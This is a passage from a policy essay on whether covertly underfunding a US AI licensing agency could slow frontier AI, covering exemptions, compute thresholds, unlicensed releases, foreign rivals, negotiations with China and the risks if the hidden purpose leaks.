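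If the federal agency fell behind, Congress could tell it to accept reports from verifiers that California had vetted. The verifiers couldn't grant federal licences themselves, but with their reports the agency would need very few staff of its own. This probably couldn't happen before 2028, unless California beats its deadline.

### Exemptions and waivers

A president could act much faster if the licensing law provided a way to. The law's sponsors would find it hard to leave one out, because in a crisis the Pentagon would want a new model immediately, and few members of Congress would want to defend making it wait nine months for a civilian agency.

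How much an exemption weakened the law would depend on its wording. If it covered any model that a company supplies to the armed forces, OpenAI could give its newest model to the Pentagon but would still need a licence to sell it to anyone else. If it also covered training, OpenAI could train the model under a defence contract and apply for a licence only when it wanted to sell it commercially. And if the president could waive the requirement whenever he thought the national interest demanded it, he could exempt every waiting model at once, which Trump could probably be easily persuaded to do.

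A definition can also create an exemption that is easy to miss. The June draft's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". That matters little in the draft, which doesn't require licences for models. But if a later bill copied the definition and required licences only for models that posed a catastrophic risk, it might unintentionally exempt a model built solely for the military.

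The executive branch may not need an exemption if it can move the agency's work to an office that has funding, as the Justice Department did with gun-rights applications. That would keep some form of review, whereas an exemption would remove it, most likely for the models with the greatest military value. The law could require companies to submit the missing tests later, but a stalled agency would have no staff to review them.

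### Staying under the threshold

Developers don't need a licence to build a model that the law doesn't cover. The June draft and the July bill both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a licensing law used the same threshold, a company planning a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations could cut it by about a fifth and avoid waiting for a licence. The model would probably be only slightly worse.

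The draft's definition counts any later training or substantial modification by the developer, so a company can't avoid the threshold simply by stopping just short of it and resuming training later. But the definition doesn't mention the computing used to make the training data. Under a release licence, a company could train an enormous model, keep it in-house and use its answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. If training the smaller model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the company could sell it without a licence.

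Better training methods would also help developers stay under the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and the law would no longer cover it. For a model that needs *C* operations today, the wait is log₂(*C*/10²⁶) years. Even an agency with no funding couldn't delay that level of ability for longer than this, though it would still delay models that needed more computing. If the computing needed fell more slowly, the delay would be longer.

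People who want slower AI might not mind this much. Companies that kept their models small to avoid the queue would give up some capability, and the threshold would effectively cap the size of training runs. But the cap is flawed as a safety measure, because a model just under it would get no review, however good it was at hacking.

### Selling without a licence

The United States has a slow licensing system for e-cigarettes and a huge unlicensed market. A 2009 law requires companies to get FDA authorisation before selling a new tobacco product. The FDA received more than 27 million applications in about five years but had authorised only 45 e-cigarettes by late May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *E-Cigarette Makers Object to How FDA Will Review Flavored Vapes* (2026).

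In *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*, Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026) used scanner data from shops and found that unauthorised products made up 69.4% of spending on e-cigarettes over four weeks. They counted 4,421 unauthorised products by barcode, and only 146 that matched something the FDA had authorised. The true share may be higher, because the data left out vape shops and websites, or a little lower, because some legal products had changed their labels and would have been hard to match.

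A faster FDA might not have kept illicit nicotine products out of shops. Under President Biden the agency also refused more than a million applications for sweet and fruity products, according to the Associated Press (2026), and shops might have sold those products even if it had refused them sooner. NACS's *Final Letter to FDA on Illicit Nicotine Products*, written on behalf of convenience stores, blames the queue, arguing that "delayed action drives illegal behavior".

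For tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, 93.1% of spending went on authorised products. For fruit, mint, sweet and all other flavours except menthol, the figure was zero, because the FDA had authorised none of them at the time. Shops sold authorised menthol products, but 73.9% of menthol spending still went on unauthorised ones, so having a legal version on sale doesn't guarantee that people will buy it.

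Some AI users might likewise choose an unlicensed model even if the best licensed one was only three months behind. More would probably be tempted if the gap was nine months or three years. A growing queue would therefore encourage people to break the law just as it began to have a real effect.

Weak enforcement has helped vape sellers. Trump promised to "save" vaping. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, in *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco…*, complained that the government had taken no substantive action against illegal products since the previous summer. A health department spokesman quoted in the Arizona Daily Star said the new guidance would strengthen enforcement. Whoever is right, a president who wanted AI models on sale could start ignoring unlicensed releases on his first day in office, without issuing a waiver or making an announcement.

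The comparison with AI is limited because thousands of shops sell e-cigarettes, while only a handful of well-known companies build frontier models. Their data centres are hard to hide, although an inspector can't tell from outside which model is being trained. If OpenAI released a model without a licence, the government would hear about it within hours. The next president might also decide to enforce the law, so large developers would probably want a firmer assurance than a friendly administration's failure to enforce it.

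Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, anyone with suitable computers can copy the model, run it and remove its safeguards. Officials could fine the publisher, if they could reach it, but they couldn't get the copies back. Unlike a vape company, which has to keep shipping products that customs officers can seize to stay in business, the publisher could supply every user who was tired of waiting for a licensed model with a single upload.

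### Which routes a statute could close

A sponsor who wanted the delay to last could write clauses to block most of these routes, and many of those clauses would look reasonable.

Keeping out industry money is the easiest, at least at first, because the sponsor only has to leave fees out of the bill. When a developer's allies proposed adding them, the sponsor could borrow an argument from Senator Ted Kennedy, who opposed drug fees for years because he feared they would make the FDA beholden to the industry. But Kennedy wanted taxpayers to fund the agency properly, and he accepted fees when he saw the harm that delays were doing. A legislator who used his argument against fees and also opposed the appropriation would have to say who should pay the reviewers.

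A cleverer sponsor would accept the fees and also copy the 1992 Act's spending floor. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* explains that Congress meant the drug fees to add to the FDA's ordinary budget, not replace it. The Act therefore set a minimum that the FDA had to spend on reviews from its ordinary budget. If spending fell below that minimum, the FDA could no longer collect or spend the fees, and GAO reports that it would have had to lay off reviewers.

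Suppose an AI agency needs 30 reviewers and can collect fees to pay for 15 of them only if Congress funds the other 15, which is the floor. If Congress funds only 14, the fees stop too. Cutting one salary therefore removes 16 reviewers, and the agency can decide only five or six of the 12 applications it receives each year. The cut might arouse suspicion, because the agency would certainly warn Congress about the effect, but the clause would not, since the drug industry had asked for fees on top of the normal budget. In most years the FDA spent 3% to 10% more than its floor to be safe, and in 2002 Congress gave it some leeway to fall short.

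The law could easily exclude private verifiers by letting only government employees approve models, on the ground that nobody should choose their own examiner, which many people sincerely believe. The sponsor could also limit waivers to models that the government uses, which would give the Pentagon what it needs without exempting commercial releases.

To stop companies from staying under the threshold, the law could count the computing used to produce a model's training data, or cover smaller models with dangerous abilities. An honest regulator might want both changes. Both would also bring in more applications, and colleagues would ask how many more reviewers the agency needed. Someone who argued for wider coverage but against hiring more reviewers would start to look odd.

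Non-enforcement is harder to prevent. The law could let state attorneys general sue companies that release models without a licence, and the June draft already gives them a similar power to enforce its transparency rules. Under that draft, however, a federal lawsuit would put the states' cases on hold. A Justice Department friendly to a developer could sue it and pursue the case slowly to keep the states' cases on hold. The sponsor would need to remove that provision, and could fairly say that he wanted the law enforced whoever was president.

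No clause could recall a published model or stop a later Congress from adding fees, so developers could still defeat the strategy by the cheapest route, which is funding the agency. Each clause that closes another route has a decent justification, and Ruth, the lobbyist who wanted the agency to have enough staff, might support them all, but she would also want guaranteed funding. If the bill closed the routes through private reviewers, waivers and small models without guaranteeing the agency's budget, a developer could offer to pay the six missing salaries and publicly ask the sponsor why he objected. It could repeat the offer every year, since the salaries would total less than it earns in an afternoon.

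## Whether development would move abroad

A developer facing a long wait for an American licence might also look outside the United States. People who warn that development would "move abroad" can mean that American companies would train their models in other countries, that researchers and investors would leave for foreign companies, or that foreign rivals would catch up while American companies waited for licences. Catching up looks by far the most likely, because the rivals are already close and wouldn't have to move anything.

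### American companies training abroad

If developers need a licence only to release a model, moving training abroad achieves very little. A model that OpenAI trained in Norway would still need a licence before Americans could use it. To escape the requirement, OpenAI would have to give up its American customers, who are presumably its most valuable.

A company might still launch abroad first if the law covered only releases in the United States. In the earlier example, a nine-month delay cost a company $37.5 million in revenue. If half its customers were abroad, it could avoid half that loss by launching everywhere else on time, and only Americans would have to wait. To prevent this, the law would need to cover releases by American companies anywhere in the world.

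Requiring a licence for training gives companies a stronger reason to move abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so a carelessly drafted law might not cover a training run in Norway.

A developer that moved abroad would still need computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10% in China. All other countries share the remaining 18%, and other customers are already using much of it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The developer would therefore probably rent from a company that has to obey US law.

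US export rules leave American developers some room to train abroad. Before November, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Commerce Department rule released on 16 November adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. But The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that chips for companies with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the companies meet reporting requirements. Google could therefore still build in Malaysia. In one of the original 40 countries, it might have to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose long export backlog could delay it there too.

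Large data centres usually take more than nine months to build, so a nine-month wait for a licence probably wouldn't justify moving abroad, though a three-year wait might. Congress could respond by making the licence apply to any training run that an American company orders or pays for, wherever the computers are. The November rule already does something similar for chips. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the centre starts using them to serve a restricted company.

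### How Chinese companies got round the chip rules

The November rule responded to companies that had already moved work abroad to avoid a licensing system. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies then increasingly rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, where they could use chips they couldn't import. According to Institute for Progress figures in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, this remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

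Smugglers brought in other chips. Epoch AI puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. (The figures for renting and smuggling cover different years and may overlap, so they can't simply be added.)

The Chinese companies mostly stayed at home and sent their computing abroad. The US government took four years to write a rule against this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China and other restricted countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide.

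An American developer could send its training runs abroad in much the same way, and might also have years before Congress stopped it, but it would have less reason to do so. The Chinese companies often couldn't buy the best chips at home, while the American developer already has data centres full of them and is only waiting for permission to train.

### Researchers and investors

There is less evidence about whether staff and investors would leave, but foreign companies currently have less to offer them. A researcher who moved to China would usually have far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, so investors who moved their money there would be backing much smaller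 businesses.

Europe isn't an obvious alternative. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of general ability as one Anthropic released the previous October. Several Chinese models were already ahead, though Mistral's score is quite uncertain.

A foreign company would also need a licence to release its model in the United States, so investors who moved their money abroad would face the same wait. The company could avoid the wait by publishing the model's weights for anyone to download, but it would then have trouble charging for them.

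If the wait lasted for years, more people might leave. Senior researchers with homes in California would probably be the last to go, and the change might first show up in where new graduates chose to work.

### How far rivals trail

The best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Every model that led the world in that period was American.

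Open-weight models, which anyone can download, matter most here because a US licensing agency can't stop people from using copies they already have. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

How large the gap looks depends on the test. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* says the distance between top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

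Government testers at CAISI found a larger gap when they tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. They put it about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two months. CAISI's evaluation included private tests, which developers can't easily prepare for. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model got 90% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 96%. On CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, the scores were 44% and 78%. The private tests are probably the better guide to what a model can do on unfamiliar work.

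Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warns against applying this figure to other abilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months, using a newer Chinese model and different tests.

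Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its other results might suggest. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts.

### The most that a delay can hold back

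These gaps limit how much an American licence can slow AI worldwide. Suppose rivals trail by *L* months, make progress independently and don't wait for American licences. If a licence delays American models by *D* months, the best model available anywhere in the world arrives late by at most

min(*D*, *L*),

the smaller of the two numbers.

For example, an American company finishes a model on 1 January 2028 and waits nine months for a licence, until 1 October. Foreign rivals are four months behind, so one of them releases an equally good model on 1 May, and the best available model is foreign until October. The nine-month queue has delayed the release of a model this capable by only four months.

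The table applies this to the waits from the earlier staffing example, with rivals either four or eight months behind.

| Wait for a licence | World's best model delayed by (*L* = 4) | Rivals ahead of licensed US models by (*L* = 4) | World's best model delayed by (*L* = 8) | Rivals ahead of licensed US models by (*L* = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | not ahead | 3 months | not ahead |
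| 9 months | 4 months | 5 months | 8 months | 1 month |
| 3 years | 4 months | 32 months | 8 months | 28 months |

Once the wait is longer than the rivals' lag, cutting the agency's budget further puts rivals further ahead of what American companies can sell but no longer delays the world's best model. If the task lengths that models can handle double every four months, a foreign model with a five-month lead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. Many American customers would switch, legally or illegally, and some might save money. AISI estimated that hacking tasks both models could solve reliably cost $6.12 each with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $15.17 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices.

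A thinly funded agency takes time to reach this point, because its queue grows gradually. If it can handle a fraction *s* of the applications it receives, public American progress runs at *s* times its former speed, and rivals catch up after

*L* / (1 − *s*) months.

If the agency has 24 of the 30 reviewers it needs, *s* is 0.8, and rivals who start four months behind catch up after 20 months. If it has 15, they catch up after eight months. Developers could stay ahead longer by combining updates and filing fewer applications.

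The bound applies to models that the public can use. A release licence doesn't delay the best existing model, since its developer can keep using it internally. A training licence does delay the best model, but the relevant gap is then between the companies' internal models, which outsiders can't measure well. That gap may be larger than the public one if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do.

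### If rivals are copying

The bound assumes that rivals would make the same progress without seeing the American models, but they may not. Some may rely on distillation, which is training on another model's answers, and they couldn't do that with a model that only its developer can use.

Suppose Chinese companies are four months behind American ones only because they copy each American model after its release, and would be 12 months behind if they worked alone. If an American model then waits nine months for its licence, a Chinese company that takes another four months to copy it finishes 13 months after the Americans did, while one that works alone finishes after 12. Both finish after the American model is released, so the licensing delay holds back the whole world by the full nine months. If Chinese companies would be only six months behind on their own, the worldwide delay is six months.

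How long rivals would take without copying therefore matters more than how far behind they are today, but nobody knows how long that would be. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. That would make sense if American models refuse most hacking requests, leaving fewer good answers to copy. But Moonshot may also have had less computing power or put more effort into other skills. Some copying would continue under a release licence, since researchers can still publish ideas or change employers while a model's licence is pending.

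Chip exports could also change the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and possibly only about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. But in December 2025 the US government decided to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Someone who wants an American delay to slow AI development worldwide should probably care about chip exports at least as much as about the licensing agency's budget.

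### Handing the lead to China

Opponents of a domestic pause say it would let China win. When Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence bill, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, responded that China wouldn't stop just because the United States did. He expected a ban to weaken the American economy and national security "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks".

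Castro has a point about a long pause on training. If Chinese companies are four to eight months behind and keep going, they could have the world's best models within a year, though they might slow down once they had nobody to copy. Under a release licence, however, American companies could keep using their newest models, as could the Pentagon with an exemption, so China would gain customers without necessarily having better technology.

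But a delay can still help even if China ignores it. If hospitals use four extra months to fix their software, they are safer whoever releases the next hacking model. Castro's argument is stronger against a delay that lasts for years, because most of that delay comes after rivals have caught up.

Supporters of a domestic pause reply that it should lead to an international one. Roll Call reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would require the new AI department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with China's president, Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had asked for a deal that both sides could verify and enforce.

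If China also agreed to hold its models back for nine months, the bound would no longer apply, and the world's best model would arrive the full nine months late. But the United States might pause and China might then refuse to sign. Supporters can answer that America's much larger share of computing power gives it time to negotiate, and that it could resume development if the talks failed.

### A delay that nobody can offer to trade

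A covert delay is poorly suited to this kind of bargaining. Suppose American and Chinese officials are discussing whether both countries should hold back new models. If Congress has openly imposed a nine-month wait, the Americans can offer to keep it as long as China does the same.

If an appropriator has secretly caused the licensing delay, American negotiators may not know they could offer it as a concession. They would probably call the backlog an embarrassment and promise to fix it. The Chinese side could see from the release dates that American models were arriving late, and benefit from the delay without giving anything in return. If the appropriator told the negotiators, they could use the information only by disclosing it to a foreign government.

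The negotiators would also have trouble threatening to end the delay if China cheated. Congress can lift an open pause by passing a law, but this delay would last until the agency cleared its backlog. In the earlier example, that took 24 reviewers two years, even after developers started filing half as many applications.

Underfunding could also make an agreement harder to negotiate and enforce. Somebody has to work out how to check whether a Chinese data centre is training a banned model. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, much of that work would presumably fall to the new department. If appropriators kept the department unstaffed to prolong the American pause, the State Department would have no technical staff there to rely on.

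A covert delay might help even without an agreement. If Chinese companies are rushing mainly because American ones are, fewer American releases could ease the pressure on them, whatever the reason for the delay. But the Chinese companies might be just as likely to speed up if they saw a chance to take the lead.

An open pause can also be a poor bargaining tool. The Sanders–Casar pause would start before China had agreed to anything, and a government that has already stopped has less to offer. Congress could improve on this by writing a pause that lapses unless China adopts a similar one by a certain date. A covert campaigner can't add that condition, because doing so would mean acknowledging the delay.

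Losing the chance to bargain with China may matter little while Trump is president, since he told the UN in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. But an underfunded agency's backlog takes years to build, so the wait for a license could be longest just when a new president, taking office in January 2029, wants something to offer China.

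## What happens if the purpose comes out

The purpose of the underfunding could leak at any point during the years it takes for a queue to build. In the earlier example, an agency short of six reviewers took three years to reach a nine-month wait. Whoever arranged the shortage would have to keep the purpose secret through three rounds of spending bills, and then for as long as they wanted the queue to last.

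### How many people would have to keep quiet

Suppose *n* people know the real purpose, and each has a chance *p* of revealing it in any given year, through a careless email, a change of heart or a new job at an AI company. If they behave independently, the chance that the secret lasts *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

If ten people know the purpose of the underfunding and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in any given year, there is a 45% chance that it stays secret for four years. The chance rises to 78% if three people know and 92% if only one does. The 2% is a guess, and real leaks aren't independent, since one forwarded email can expose everyone copied on it.

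A lone appropriator has the best odds of keeping the purpose secret, but she controls only the budget. She couldn't write the default rule, keep user fees out of the licensing law or close the routes through private verifiers and waivers. Unless others happened to do those things for honest reasons, she would need help from the bill's sponsor, some of the sponsor's staff and probably the advocates who suggested the wording.

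The shortage would be public. If the agency asks for 30 reviewers and the spending law pays for 24, a reporter can work out that a queue will form. She can't tell from the numbers whether anyone intended the queue, but she and the companies waiting in it know whom to ask.

Those companies could pay lawyers to look for documents. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records and sue if it refuses. The Act doesn't cover Congress or private campaign groups, so the companies couldn't use it to get an email from Dave, the lobbyist who wanted the queue, to a senator's aide. They might well get one he sent to an official at the licensing agency.

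Congressional investigators can also demand private emails. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that after the midterms, Senator Ed Markey joked that new forests would have to be planted to print all the subpoenas Democrats had in mind for tech executives. A later Republican majority could subpoena the campaigners.

### The letters to the banks

The crypto industry has already shown what a rich company can find out about a quiet government delay. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and supervises many American banks. In March 2022, one of its officials wrote to a bank about a proposed crypto product. According to Blockworks' *Coinbase's fray with the FDIC continues*, he said the agency hadn't yet determined what filings it would need and added, "we respectfully ask that you pause all crypto asset-related activity." The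 next month, the FDIC publicly asked all the banks it supervised to report any crypto plans.

Another letter, from redacted documents that the FDIC (2025) released, went to a bank that wanted to let customers buy and sell Bitcoin in its app. The bank had described the plan to the FDIC in May 2021. In October 2022, the FDIC asked it to hold off until a review was complete, gave no date for finishing the review and told the bank to keep the letter confidential.

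The FDIC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, described the requests to 24 banks in an October 2023 report, but the text of the letters stayed private. Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, had a research firm, History Associates, request the records. The FDIC refused, and a lawsuit followed in June 2024.

Coinbase published redacted letters that December. Its chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, said they showed that "Operation Chokepoint 2.0", the industry's name for an alleged plan to cut crypto off from banks, "wasn't just some crypto conspiracy theory". In January 2025 he accused the FDIC of reading the request too narrowly in order to withhold other letters. ForkLog reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis threatened criminal charges if the agency had destroyed documents.

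On 5 February the FDIC released 790 pages, including 64 records of its correspondence with the 24 banks. Grewal (2025) testified to Congress the next day and attached the inspector general's report and the March 2022 letter. On 14 March the FDIC produced two more documents, removed some earlier redactions and said it had finished looking for pause letters. Two weeks later it withdrew its 2022 notice and told banks they could start permitted crypto activities without asking first.

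The order of events suggests that the lawsuit didn't end the policy. The inspector general had described the letters 17 months before the reversal, and the policy had stayed in place. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections before Coinbase published anything. (Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.) Trump, who had courted the industry, then won. By the time the FDIC released the 790 pages, he was in office and the agency had new leadership, so the biggest disclosure was partly a result of the change in policy. The new officials would probably have dropped the policy anyway, though the letters gave them a good justification and perhaps made them move faster.

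The letters also don't settle what the FDIC wanted. The officials who wrote them may have been trying to drive crypto out of banking, or they may have been cautious supervisors who didn't understand Bitcoin and were slow to learn about it. Coinbase got a lot of political use out of the letters without proving which motive was the real one. An AI developer could do the same with an internal message from the licensing agency that told reviewers to take their time.

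### Nuclear power and the Sierra Club

Some opponents of nuclear power revealed their motives, but these attracted little attention for decades. In the 1960s the utility Pacific Gas and Electric planned a nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon on the California coast. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, endorsed the site, but Martin Litton, one of its directors, fought the decision.

In 2016, the pro-nuclear campaigner Michael Shellenberger argued in *Clean Energy Is on the Decline* that a handful of club activists had opposed cheap power because it would bring more people and industry to California. When the public disliked that message, he said, they switched to frightening people about radiation. He quoted Litton as saying that he didn't really care about nuclear accidents "because there are too many people anyway", and that "playing dirty if you have a noble end" was fine.

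Litton's confession is very damaging, but it is stronger evidence about him than about the Sierra Club. Schrepfer (1992) recounts in *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985* that the members rejected Litton's allies by three to one in 1969, along with a motion to oppose the plant. As late as 1972, the board twice declined to oppose nuclear power.

The club changed its mind in 1974, after two discoveries about safety. Federal hearings had shown that officials' confidence in reactors' emergency cooling rested on computer models that nobody had tested in a working plant. Geologists had also found a large fault about two and a half miles from Diablo Canyon. Even then, the club didn't withdraw its support for the Diablo plant until 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. A group using safety as a pretext would hardly have waited that long.

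The board was also open about its views on growth. Its resolution opposed new reactors until governments had dealt with safety problems and with "energy over-use and unnecessary economic growth". The current version of Sierra Club's *Nuclear Power* (1974), last amended in 2016, has conditions on safety and regulation but none on growth, so someone who read only that version might think the club had hidden its growth motive.

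Litton's remarks played no visible part in the nuclear industry's troubles or in its later return to favour. By 1983 utilities had cancelled 18 reactors, deferred 27 and stopped ordering new ones. Schrepfer attributes this to flat demand for electricity, an oil glut, burdensome licensing and public opposition, much of it due to Three Mile Island. Some environmentalists came to support nuclear power in the 2000s because of climate change and air pollution. The remarks were useful mainly for embarrassing later opponents of nuclear power, though most of them had probably never heard of Litton.

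### What judges do with a hidden motive

If an appropriator admitted in a leaked email that she had cut the AI agency's budget to slow AI, the email might not help developers much in court, because judges rarely ask why legislators voted as they did.

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, so the state law could stand only if it had another purpose. California said the purpose was economic, because plants with nowhere to put their waste might have to shut down and leave customers with the bill. The utility PG&E argued that the real purpose was safety.

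In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted California's explanation. The Court saw little point in looking for a single true motive, because legislators can vote for the same bill for different reasons. It added that the state could have stopped new plants anyway by refusing on economic grounds to certify them.

Judges trust agencies less, and agencies have to give honest reasons for their decisions. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the next census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But documents released in lawsuits showed that Ross had started working on the question about a week into his job, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

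In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five justices concluded that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census "seems to have been contrived", and sent the decision back to his department. Ross lost because the one reason he gave didn't match what he had done. The justices didn't say that he could never ask about citizenship, or that officials must disclose every political reason they have. The government dropped the question soon afterwards.

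The appropriator who describes her budget cut as thrift is therefore in much the same position as California's legislators, because the spending law would stay valid even if everyone knew she was lying. The head of the licensing agency, however, is in Ross's position. If she left posts empty to create a queue and told applicants she couldn't find qualified people, a judge who saw strong signs of bad faith might let the developers read her emails and question her staff. If the developers won, she would have to decide again and give her real reasons.

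Appropriators have the most control over the agency's money but face the least legal risk if the purpose comes out. Their risk is political. An AI developer that obtained an email in which an appropriator stated the purpose would give it to newspapers and to the appropriator's colleagues.

### What critics of licensing already say

Opponents of AI licensing were already suspicious of it without leaked evidence of a hidden purpose. In 2023 R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* warned that a new AI regulator would end up serving the big AI companies, a problem known as regulatory capture. It also argued that formal audits would create "several veto points that opponents of AI could use to slow progress". This is close to the covert strategy of slowing AI by underfunding the regulator, although R Street was writing about audits and didn't mention the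 regulator's budget.

Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators*, also from 2023, made a milder charge. It argued that licensing AI, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft supported, might "inadvertently" have much the same effect as the pause others wanted. It said this could happen because officials get blamed for approving a dangerous product but not for delaying a useful one.

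The argument came back in 2026, when Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the administration might require companies to prove that advanced AI models were safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replied that such a rule would put the benefits of AI behind a "bureaucratic gate" where large companies could afford to wait but start-ups couldn't.

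In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro predicted that technical decisions would become political. But he also asked Congress to give CAISI, the federal testing centre, more money to evaluate frontier models. An opponent of licensing and an honest supporter of it can therefore both want the spending bill to include more money for testing.

These critics mostly object to what licensing would do, whatever its supporters intend. None of them accuses anyone of planning to understaff the agency. A leaked email would let them make the much stronger charge that some supporters had wanted the delays all along.

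### Industry money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors also have organisations that could spread the story. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which raised a huge fund, punished candidates who backed regulation the industry disliked and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to push for light national rules that override state laws. Public First followed a few months later and supports stricter rules.

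| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to a tracker that covers only House and Senate races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Both the $110 million and the $79 million are less than Fairshake's $166 million.

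The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future lost some donor support because of the victory. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the group's only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again. By late October, Sledge found, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Groups linked to Leading the Future did spend $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024.

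Its 41 wins are less impressive than they look, because many were in safe seats and some of the winners don't share its views. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted, in the syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit, that members of Congress would be much more afraid of angering those voters than of the industry's money.

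Exposure could give Leading the Future a more effective message. The group ended the campaign with just over $20 million, enough for two more efforts the size of the one against Bores. It struggled when the argument was about whether to regulate an unpopular industry. An advert about campaigners who tricked Congress might do better, because even voters who distrust OpenAI can object to being lied to.

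### Who would pay for it

If Dave wrote the email that revealed the purpose, he would probably lose his job, and his organisation would lose its access to Congress. The appropriator might lose a committee post or an election. Both chose that risk, but the disclosure would also hurt Ruth, who lobbied for the same bill and asked for a bigger budget.

A senator who had trusted the bill's supporters would have to work out which of them had deceived her. Ruth could point to her old letters asking for more reviewers. Martin, who expected a queue and kept quiet about it, would have a harder time clearing himself, since his silence looks much the same as Dave's. A busy senator might instead stop taking calls from anyone who works on AI safety.

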